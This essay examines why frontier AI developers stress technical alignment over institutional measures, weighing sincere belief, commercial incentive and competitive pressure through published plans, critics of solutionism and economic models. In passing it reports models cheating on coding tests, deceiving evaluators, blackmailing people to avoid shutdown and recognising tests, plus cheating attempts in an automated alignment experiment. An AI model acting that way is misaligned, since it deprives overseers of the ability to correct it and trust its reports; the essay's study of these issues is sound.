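# Why frontier AI developers emphasise technical safety: belief, profit or competition

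## What needs explaining about the developers' emphasis on technical safety

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies three leaders: Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. All three have warned publicly that AI could do catastrophic harm, yet they continue to build it. When they explain how they are addressing the danger, most of the detail is about engineering: how to train a model to behave well, how to test it, and how to catch it when it misbehaves. They also mention laws, outside audits and agreed pauses, but mostly as things for others to provide.

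Critics, employees and the companies give different reasons for the emphasis on technical safety. The argument gets muddled quickly, partly because "safety" covers many different activities.

### The terms

Technical alignment is research and engineering that aims to make an AI system act as its developer intends. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the sort they preferred. Alignment is narrower than safety because it concerns only what the developer intends. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that a well-aligned system could still do catastrophic damage if malicious people used it, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make this more likely.

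A technical measure is any safety step that acts on the model or its software, such as a filter that blocks dangerous content in the model's inputs and outputs. An institutional measure binds people or organisations, such as California's law SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for incident reporting.

Some measures fall between the two. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a "frontier AI safety framework" in 2025. In these frameworks, developers promise particular safeguards if their models reach particular levels of danger. OpenAI's has a "critical" level at which the company would halt further development until the safeguards are good enough. Such a promise does bind the organisation, but the company writes the rule, decides when it applies and can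 rewrite it, and Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance. As a rough test, a measure is institutional only in a weak sense if the developer could drop it on its own.

The safety tax is whatever a developer gives up, in performance, time or money, to make a system safer. Filters need extra computing power, which is a small tax. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a larger one. In August 2026 OpenAI saw early signs that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the loss, so total research computing barely changed.

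### What the published plans contain

Two of the main documents date from 2023 and are now history, though the ideas in them are very much alive.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave two reasons for worry. The first, which it called the technical alignment problem, was that people may be unable to tell whether a system much cleverer than they are is behaving well, much as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The second was social. Rapid progress could disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power between nations, and competitive races could push companies or governments to deploy untrustworthy systems.

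Anthropic's research programme mostly addresses the alignment problem. It includes interpretability (working out what a neural network is computing internally), scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI), and experiments in which researchers train small models to deceive so that they can study the result. Anthropic also described work on the effects of AI on society. It argued that it had to build large models to do any of this properly, since some dangers and some safety methods appear only at scale.

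Anthropic set out three scenarios for how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already nearly sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. If technical work failed in this way, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that "the world's institutions" could prevent the development of dangerous AI. The company did plan some restraints on itself, including commitments to build past certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards. But it left stopping the field to others, who would depend on a warning from a company that would lose a great deal by giving it. Anthropic conceded that the signs of the pessimistic scenario might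 be sudden and hard to spot.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, from the same year (2023), is starker. It opens with the possibility that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could arrive within the decade and lead to human extinction. It says that managing the risk would require, among other things, new institutions for governance and a solution to alignment. It mentions the institutions in half a sentence, but for alignment it announces a new team with two named leaders, a four-year deadline and a pledge, not yet fulfilled, of 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date. OpenAI called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem", though it also mentioned related social questions and said it was consulting experts from other disciplines so that its technical solutions would take these questions into account.

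The method was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems. The first such researcher would itself need aligning, and OpenAI described three steps for that:

1. Train it with the help of other AI systems, which would assess work too difficult for people to assess alone.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
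3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and confirm that the checks catch them.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, gave the same outline in an AXRP interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), and put the deadline at mid-2027.

Google DeepMind's researchers have been the most explicit about what technical work cannot do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, which they think could plausibly exist by 2030. They divide the dangers into misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes by the AI, and "structural" risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, so that no single developer could prevent them by fixing its own system. Their plan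 covers only misuse and misalignment. To address misalignment, they propose training the model to have the right aims, then guarding against it anyway, as a security team would guard against an employee it did not trust.

They leave structural risks out because those often require new norms or institutions. They write that governance is "equally if not more important" than the technical side, because if one developer installs safeguards and another does not, an attacker will use the other's model. They add that restraint by careful companies may achieve little if a careless one races ahead. They still spend the rest of the document, which is more than a hundred pages long, on the technical side.

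The idea of having AI do alignment research has outlasted the 2023 team. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it now had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It argues in part that such a system could also work on alignment. The Decoder reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented these targets along with a five-layer safety scheme. The first four layers (value alignment, goal alignment, reliability and resistance to attack) are properties of the model; he called the fifth systemic safety.

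Anthropic has partly tested the idea. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether language models could help to align themselves. In August the company reported an experiment in which Claude worked alone on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed a fix, trained a model with it, tested the result and tried again. Its methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one. A weaker Claude model then worked for 60 hours on an early version of a stronger one and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic had released after its normal alignment training.

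Those numbers are striking, but they have some large caveats. A monitor found attempts at cheating in 39 of roughly 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which any real product would undergo. Anthropic's full technical report cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 work for the expectation that developers may eventually hand alignment research to AI agents, so Anthropic's research follows fairly directly from theirs.

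Frontier developers differ in how much weight they give automation. Shah and colleagues treat it as a way to speed up alignment research but decline to make it the main goal. Opinion outside the companies is more pessimistic. Fortune (2026) reported that some people hope AI that improves AI will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear the whole enterprise. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to systems that build their own successors. A useful automated alignment researcher has to be a very capable model, so under this plan the work of making AI safer overlaps considerably with making it more powerful, which is convenient for a company whatever its reasons for emphasising safety.

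In these documents, the developers describe methods and start projects for technical work, sometimes with staff and a deadline, but for institutional work they mostly state a need. They do make some specific institutional proposals. By September 2026, OpenAI was saying that the law should require companies to track publicly how far AI has taken over AI research. The technical focus of a technical paper is also weak evidence of a company's overall priorities, because the work of its policy department would not appear in a research agenda.

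### Three questions inside one

"Why do they emphasise technical safety?" is really three questions:

1. Why does a company talk about the dangers of its own product at all?
2. Why does it favour technical measures over institutional ones?
3. Why does it keep building?

There are three competing explanations for why developers emphasise technical safety. The belief explanation is that they think technical work can solve the problem. The commercial explanation is that technical safety is compatible with building and selling AI, and often helps with both. The race explanation is that they expect rivals to build it anyway, so stopping alone would achieve little.

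People often argue as if one of these had to answer everything. None does so without help.

The race explanation is strongest on why a company keeps building and much weaker on why it would prefer technical measures. A company caught in a race it dislikes should want a rule that binds everyone, since it could then slow down without losing its place. Shah and colleagues call for shared standards on roughly these grounds. The race explains a preference for engineering only with a further assumption, such as that no rule could bind the rivals who matter.

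Belief easily explains why developers prefer technical measures and why they talk about the risks, since people who are sincerely worried tend to say so. It doesn't explain why they build frontier models. Someone who is confident that a problem has a technical solution could still want to find the solution before building the product. Anthropic's claim that safety research requires frontier models would explain why it builds them, but that is a separate claim, and it could be false even if alignment is solvable.

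Commercial motives easily explain why developers build frontier AI. They also explain much of the preference for technical safety work. Delaney and colleagues list reputation, regulation and usefulness as the business incentives for safety research, and point out that RLHF began as a safety technique and turned out to make models more helpful. It is harder to explain commercially why developers warn that the technology might end in human extinction, since a company protecting its reputation would normally tell customers that its product is safe. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, argues that the warnings double as advertising, because a machine dangerous enough to threaten humanity must also be powerful enough to be worth buying. That may be right, but it is an addition to the commercial explanation and needs its own evidence.

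### Whose motives, and what they would prove

A company has no single mind, so "motive" here means any consideration whose removal would change the company's decisions. This can differ from what motivates its employees. A researcher may spend years on RLHF out of fear of catastrophe while the employer pays for the work because it makes a chatbot people will buy. The researcher's sincerity is then poor evidence of the employer's motive. The Gradient's essayist grants that most people at OpenAI are not there purely to get rich, but still holds that an organisation's objectives are distinct from those of its members.

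Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale AI risks was an important motive in the founding of all three leading companies, but that companies may become more driven by profit as the sums of money involved grow. They left values out of their analysis, partly because it was unclear which lines of research those values would favour. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 strategy, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that Anthropic had left out incentives, both those of its founders, funders and employees and those of the organisation itself, though all of them would face enormous pressure to accelerate.

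Even if the commercial explanation were entirely correct, it would not follow that the methods fail. A drug company runs trials because it wants to sell the drug, but that motive doesn't determine whether the drug lowers blood pressure. Even the essay in The Gradient, which suggests that much alignment work is product development in disguise, does not call the research worthless or ask anyone to stop doing it. Equally, researchers can be sincere and still be wrong about whether their methods work.

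Motives affect which methods get funded, which results a company publishes, and how far outsiders should trust a company's assessment of its own work. In the August experiment, Claude devised the fixes and another Claude model looked for cheating. A reader who suspects Anthropic's motives has good reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment, and Anthropic has released the software that would let them.

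## The view that developers believe technology will solve the problem

Critics who think developers put too much faith in engineering usually call this faith solutionism. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, borrowed the word from architecture and urban planning, where it was already an insult. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), he applied it to Silicon Valley's habit of treating complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers.

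Morozov mostly objects to how people define the problem. Online courses, one of his examples, may teach facts very well, but if education means learning to think critically, they solve a different problem, and cost-conscious administrators may well settle for solving that one. He grants that many of the problems solutionists take on are important, and he doesn't claim that their solutions are unlikely to work. So a developer can't answer him just by showing that its methods work as designed.

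Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) brought the idea into machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a paper about attempts to build fair algorithms. Their running example is software that scores defendants for risk to help a judge decide on bail. A designer might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some level if the court uses certain thresholds. But judges follow the scores only some of the time, and a judge who overrides them more often for one group than for another breaks the guarantee, because fairness depends on the court's decisions and the designer measured only the software.

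Selbst and colleagues describe five such mistakes, which they call traps. The solutionism trap is the failure to see that the best solution may not involve technology. A designer can avoid some of the other traps by modelling more of the court, including the judge. But someone who starts with the software and works outwards never gets the chance to ask whether anyone should build it. They also borrow the idea of "closure by redefinition of the problem" from the sociology of technology, in which people redefine a problem to fit a solution they already have.

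### How critics apply the charge to alignment

One of Pi's (2025) main charges in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* is that the field treats AGI as inevitable and works on managing its risks, when nobody has settled whether AGI is a desirable goal. Pi points out that societies have faced this sort of question before, with nuclear weapons and human embryo research, and that treaties and ethical rules limited the research itself as well as its uses. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make much the same complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They argue that a speculative forecast about AGI becomes a fixed constraint on policy, when AGI ought to be treated as one of the outcomes that policy could promote or avoid.

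*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how such beliefs spread through an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community grew up around the study of existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper imagines a computer science student who joins a student group, reads about superintelligence, takes a job building language models, and spends her spare time on safety papers from the same forums. Someone who followed this path could hold entirely sincere but rather narrow beliefs.

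*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes the earlier work's claim that this community's proposals "have converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". That may be too strong, since people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) about how AI safety might prevent disaster talked about technical solutions, but also about sensible regulation and spreading a safety mindset among AI researchers.

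Smart and colleagues, three of whom work at Google Research or Google DeepMind, read 94 papers on "value alignment". Most of the papers never defined a value. They relied heavily on preferences instead, which risks reducing a complicated idea to which of two answers someone picked. This looks like closure by redefinition. But Smart and colleagues found the papers by following citations to four well-known ones, all closely tied to training models on human preferences, so the search was bound to find many papers that relied on preferences. The search method doesn't explain the lack of definitions as easily.

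Other critics doubt that safety can be solved at all. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* (2023), Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger recall that engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, so women died in crashes at much higher rates. They see safety as a human problem "to be wisely managed". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that alignment changes with the environment a model works in, so no training run can settle it permanently. It still treats technical alignment as a useful way to control risk, but only alongside political and institutional measures. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) warns that people who believe they have achieved perfect alignment will stop watching just when the most dangerous drift begins. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes furthest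 and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron.

The analogy with fairness fits some parts of AI safety better than others. Equal treatment in court depends heavily on the judge, but whether a model lies to the people testing it depends much more on the model, so an engineer can reasonably call that an engineering problem. The critics have a stronger case when they ask whose intentions the model should serve, who may use it and whether anyone should build it, because better training can't settle those questions.

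### The optimists' case

Optimists reply that alignment is a machine-learning problem, and that researchers can solve such problems through experiment. In 2023 this was mostly a hope. So few people had worked on alignment that it was hard to judge its difficulty from the lack of progress, and optimists expected better models to let researchers replace thought experiments with real ones. By early 2026 they could cite results in support of their view.

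Developers have also had some luck. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. At the time, the dominant systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games of Go against itself. Language models instead learn from vast amounts of human writing, and pick up a good deal about human values from it. Progress has also come in fairly small steps. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. He doesn't expect any new model to give its owner a decisive advantage, because models need so much capital and have improved so smoothly.

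Jan Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, gave a more detailed version of the case in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. Early in 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo. Developers were making much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and the models were cheating on coding tests and deceiving evaluators. Most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He says the fears in the memo have not been borne out.

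Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Anthropic also added some fairly simple training data aimed at behaviour like blackmail, and Leike reports that the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero.

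These scores may be misleading if a model behaves well because it can tell that it is being tested. Leike says that Anthropic found and removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. The finished model was less aware of being tested and also less misaligned, so he thinks test-awareness explains only a minor part of the improvement. He calls the auditing measure "very imperfect" but the best one available. Anthropic also helped to build the measure and uses it to guide its own training.

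The optimists also expect their methods to improve as the models do. Leike reports that by January Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants. This is why Leike still backs the plan from his time at OpenAI, in which an automated alignment researcher works on how to align superintelligence. His team would have to trust this researcher more than themselves, but they could check its work because the work is in their own field. Leike also argues that if humans could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, the model could too.

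Much depends on that "if". Leike says that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. He also admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where nobody has a reliable way to score the answer, though he hopes to get around most of these. A good objection from one reader of his post is that science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, would tend to make the same mistakes, with nobody independent to catch them.

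In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, writes that models have become better aligned as they became more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes. He is encouraged that models show little sign of scheming or colluding, because this lets developers use one model to monitor another where humans can no longer supervise adequately. But he doesn't think AI can take over alignment research from here, because the research will need many rounds of experiments and companies will meanwhile be giving AI increasingly consequential work, including research on AI itself.

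### Three attitudes behind one charge

"Developers believe in a technical solution" could mean any of these:

1. Confidence: they expect technical work to succeed.
2. A bet: they think technical work is the best contribution they can make, whether or not they expect it to succeed.
3. A narrow definition: they describe the problem in a way that leaves only technical answers.

Only confidence that technology will solve the problem is a forecast of success. A developer could bet on a technical solution while expecting it to fail, or define the problem narrowly while thinking it hopeless.

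The clearest statements of confidence in Transformer's article come from people outside the frontier developers. One is Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at two AI safety research organisations, FAR.AI and Redwood Research. Another is David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Among the developers' own staff, Leike comes closest to this confidence. He says he has never been more optimistic, but also that aligning superintelligence is unsolved and success is not guaranteed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how present methods will cope with it. A handful of people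 in one article is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that confidence is highest inside the companies.

Critics sometimes treat developers' confidence that they can build AGI as confidence that they can make it safe. Loi and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in early 2025 that the company was now confident it knew how to build AGI. His statement doesn't show whether he thinks OpenAI can make AGI safe.

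Barak's essay illustrates the bet. He thinks the worst news is that society isn't ready for AI. He says governments are failing to deal with biological and cyber threats and economic disruption, to pass laws that protect democracy, and to work internationally on safety. He calls this perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and doubts that governments would use the time well. He then returns to his own research on making alignment improve faster. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind belong here too, as does Anthropic in its 2023 strategy, since neither assumes that technical work will be enough.

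The bet makes more sense for a researcher than for a company. A machine-learning researcher who switched to drafting treaties would probably be bad at it. A company can hire people who are good at it, and can also decide what to build and when to release it. So before a company can claim that technical work is its best available contribution, it has to rule out quite a few other options. Barak rules out a pause in one sentence. He may be right, but commercial interest or fear of rivals could easily affect a judgement like that without the person noticing.

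OpenAI's 2023 phrase "fundamentally a machine learning problem" is the clearest example of a narrow definition, though OpenAI did qualify it. Barak's technical aim is also narrow. He wants machines that have good values but obey faithfully, and do not "legislate from the bench" as an overreaching judge might. This aim doesn't settle whose orders the machines should follow. Barak clearly knows this, because one of his political worries is a state whose tax inspectors are AI systems running in a data centre. He defines the problem narrowly for his research and doesn't claim that his definition covers everything that could go wrong.

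AI safety can be defined broadly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, on which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Both liability laws and interpretability research would then count. They find that this definition is in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk.

Morozov's criticism applies to people who define the problem narrowly and then forget that they did. It applies much less to Barak, who describes the wider problem and chooses to work on part of it. The claim that safety is a continuing task doesn't separate the two sides very well, since Leike also says people have to keep doing the work. They disagree more about who should do it. Leike describes researchers at a company adjusting their safeguards with each new model, whereas the critics want public institutions to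 have a say in what the company does.

### Whether people who fear extinction can be solutionists

The obvious difficulty with the belief explanation is that the people it describes often sound frightened. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of the other two leading developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei has since put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Transformer. In its 2023 strategy, Anthropic also allowed for the possibility that nobody should build advanced AI.

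Signing a statement takes little effort, and Pi suspects companies such as OpenAI of using talk of danger as strategic communication. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent researchers who weren't selling chatbots, signed the same statement, so people could evidently believe it without a commercial reason, though this doesn't show that the chief executives who signed were sincere. If they were, they weren't simply confident that technology would solve the problem. The statement also doesn't suggest that the remedy is technical. Governments deal with pandemics and nuclear weapons largely through public-health agencies and treaties, so if comparing AI risk to them suggests any remedy, it is an institutional one.

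Confidence in AI safety can be compatible with fear of disaster, depending on how much risk is considered acceptable. Someone who sees a 25 per cent chance of disaster still thinks disaster is unlikely, and might call that optimism, but the same risk would be unacceptable for a bridge. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe, aligned AI is possible, but that companies would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. He doesn't expect them to manage it without regulation.

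The best reply to the difficulty is that a person can be terrified of a risk and still see only technical remedies for it. If the danger is a machine that is cleverer than people and has the wrong aims, a law can delay the machine or punish whoever built it, but it can't give the machine the right aims. If someone will build it eventually, someone has to know how to give it those aims. On this view, the more frightened people are, the more technical work they should want. OpenAI's 2023 superalignment announcement followed this reasoning.

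The reply is coherent, but fear explains why a company builds frontier models no better than confidence does. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes somebody who believes that extinction is a real possibility and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until alignment is solved. This person shares the developers' fear and their idea that alignment can be solved once and for all, but draws the opposite conclusion.

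Some people who work on the technical side also favour political remedies. Barak wants regulation and international collaboration. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent given political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. People with views like these concentrate on engineering partly because they expect little from governments. OpenAI, Barak's employer, has some influence over whether that expectation proves correct.

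## The view that technical safety is emphasised because it suits a business

According to the commercial explanation, companies pay for technical safety because it benefits them. It can make a model more useful, attract customers and staff, and give the company some influence over the rules it will have to follow. It also lets the company keep selling the product. Low expectations of governments alone would not explain why companies fund this kind of engineering over others.

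### What a company gets back

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of safety work that makes a model more useful. A language model that has only learned to predict text can often answer a question, but it may also ramble or swear. Since people can't compare every answer it might give, developers train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores to train the language model.

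*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, showed how commercially valuable a technique from alignment research could be. The researchers used human feedback to train versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and called the results InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The technique had made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size, and small models are much cheaper to run. But the raters were judging which answers they liked, so the result isn't evidence that the technique would control a system much cleverer than they were.

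Dario Amodei himself says in Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025), a December profile in Fortune, that Anthropic found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarised his argument as being that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster.

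There is some evidence that customers value safety. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that the firm's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. But Kahn also reports that Claude was winning business largely because it did better at tasks companies cared about, particularly coding. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some of its office software because Claude was better with spreadsheets and presentations. "Reliability" is also a broad term. A bank that wants a model to follow instructions and not make things up is paying for alignment but not for protection against catastrophe.

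An emphasis on safety can also help a company keep staff. According to Kahn, Anthropic's mission made it easier to keep researchers while Meta was reportedly offering some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Customers' preferences also affect which technical problems a company works on. Amodei argues that companies with consumer products tend to sell their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make the products addictive. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, argues that developers have worked hard to keep models within their guardrails, yet major models still flatter people and sound confident without good grounds. Those are also technical problems, but users tend to like the results. Developers' neglect of them would be hard to explain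 if belief in technical fixes were their only motive. The neglect isn't total, since sycophancy was one of the ten failures in Anthropic's August experiment, but researching a problem costs a company less than selling a product that pleases users less.

Early safety work can give a company influence over regulation. A company that has already designed a safety test can offer it to legislators who have nothing to start from, and it will naturally offer one that it can pass. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose safety frameworks that they write themselves. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of playing up threats to win support for rules that it was best placed to follow. Economists call this kind of influence regulatory capture. But a company's test may still be the best one available, and independent experts helped to develop the frameworks, so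 a law that resembles company practice isn't proof of capture.

Finally, a filter uses some computing power but lets a company keep selling its product, which a pause would not. Kahn lists several of Claude's safeguards: Anthropic removes some papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, runs other models that screen prompts and answers, and has a team that investigates suspicious users. Customers can keep using Claude while these safeguards are in place. Technical work doesn't always suit the business, however, because a test may give a company reason to hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026.

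### Alignment as product development

Jessica Dai argues in an essay for The Gradient that these incentives have shaped alignment research itself. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest. Dai thinks it is much easier to specify values for a generally useful product than values that would prevent a catastrophe, and easier to take a rough average of people's preferences than to deal with their disagreements. She calls the RLHF approach "almost exactly tailored to build better products", and points out that companies were already using focus groups to do much the same thing.

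Dai also thinks the method produces a chatbot that *sounds* good. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, and both invented a shy, studious, diligent girl called Mei. The developers had taught the models to avoid racial slurs, but the models still produced the stereotype. One of the principles Anthropic used to train Claude was to prefer the response that "implies" that the system wants only the good of humanity, and a model could learn to imply that without wanting it.

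Dai finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main lines of alignment research suit product development so well. But a model that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and hard to sell, so someone who cared only about danger would also work on making it obey. We would therefore expect the overlap whether developers were motivated by safety or by profit. Safety work that customers never notice would be much better evidence of motive, but Dai's 2023 essay mostly discusses RLHF and a version of it in which an AI compares the outputs. Finding out whether the rest of the research follows the market would require counting the papers.

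### Calculation and filtering

The commercial explanation has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, executives work out which safety projects are profitable and choose those. In the weak version, nobody has to make that calculation. Researchers propose projects for many reasons, but the ones that improve a product get more money, computing power and staff, so they become more common over a few years.

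Suppose a company can afford one of two safety measures, each costing $5 million. The first makes the model follow instructions more closely, which reduces risk a little and adds $8 million to the value of the product. The second reduces risk much more, but customers never notice it, so it adds nothing. The company would gain $3 million from the first and lose $5 million on the second. These figures are the same whether its head of research is terrified of AI or thinks the danger is nonsense, so if profit decides, the company will choose the first measure in either case.

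The terrified one could insist on the second measure, but the company would be $8 million worse off than a rival that chose the first, and the rival could spend that money on its next model.

This works only because the harm falls on other people. Suppose the second measure would prevent an average of $20 million of harm to outsiders and the first would prevent $5 million. If a law made the company pay for all of that harm, the first measure would be worth $8 million after costs and the second $15 million, so profit would pick the second. Beliefs would then matter too, because the company would have to estimate the risk to know what it stood to lose. (Liability can't do this for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.)

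Some critics argue that a developer has to behave like a profit-maximiser to stay at the frontier, whatever its founders feel. Frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power, and only big technology companies and large investors, who want a return, can pay for it. They won't put billions into a developer that might hold back a profitable model for unselfish reasons when they could fund a rival that would release it.

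The favourite example is OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, offered jobs to Altman and his staff, and he was back in charge within days. Amodei has described a similar pressure. TechRadar quotes him as saying that if a company's business model conflicts with its values, "either you betray your own values, or you become irrelevant", so it should pick a model that fits them. That isn't always possible. Kahn also quotes a message to staff about reluctantly seeking money from Persian Gulf states, in which Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever profit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, February 2026) reported his admission that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure.

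A company can survive without maximising profit. Investors backed OpenAI when it capped their returns, and they backed Anthropic although it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Large companies can often forgo some profit because their markets aren't perfectly competitive. Caution can also be profitable, since a serious accident could drive away investors and staff and bring in regulators. Commercial pressure probably makes unprofitable safety work rarer without eliminating it.

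### What economic models add

Two economic models show more exactly when a company seeking profit would invest in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, imagines one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, it damages the agency's reputation but not the provider's.

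The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider for using the model, adds any further safety training it wants, and competes for customers. The provider never pays for an accident, so it spends on safety only because a safer model saves the agencies money, which lets it charge them more. Its training helps every agency, so it gains more when there are more of them.

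But the provider gets only part of what the agencies save. Suppose it can bargain for half. If an extra dollar of training would save the agencies $1.50 in total, the industry as a whole would gain, but the provider would get back only 75 cents, so it doesn't spend the dollar. The agencies would pay for more training as a group, but they negotiate separately, so none of them pays for it.

Tsoy's formulas show how large the gap can be. Take the case where the agencies pay running costs plus a flat fee and still do some safety training of their own. The provider then does this fraction of the training that would maximise the industry's total profit:

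$$\phi^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

Here φ is the provider's share of the gains from each deal, and ρ measures how well its training data carry over to the agencies' particular tasks. Both lie between 0 and 1. If both are one half, the model's total safety, including what it started with, is only a quarter of the ideal amount.

The agencies tend to spend more on safety than would suit the industry, because a firm with fewer costly accidents can take business from its rivals. The provider can also overspend if competition between the agencies is fierce and it does so much safety work that they stop doing any. So Tsoy says only that the provider "may" underinvest.

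This is good support for part of the commercial explanation. A provider with no interest in safety would still pay for alignment because its customers would pay for it. But Tsoy considers only smaller failures, such as toxic language and bad advice, that more training data can reduce, and deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. A customer such as a travel agency has little reason to pay more to reduce a risk of extinction that everybody shares. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful, which removes the hardest choices, those between safety and usefulness.

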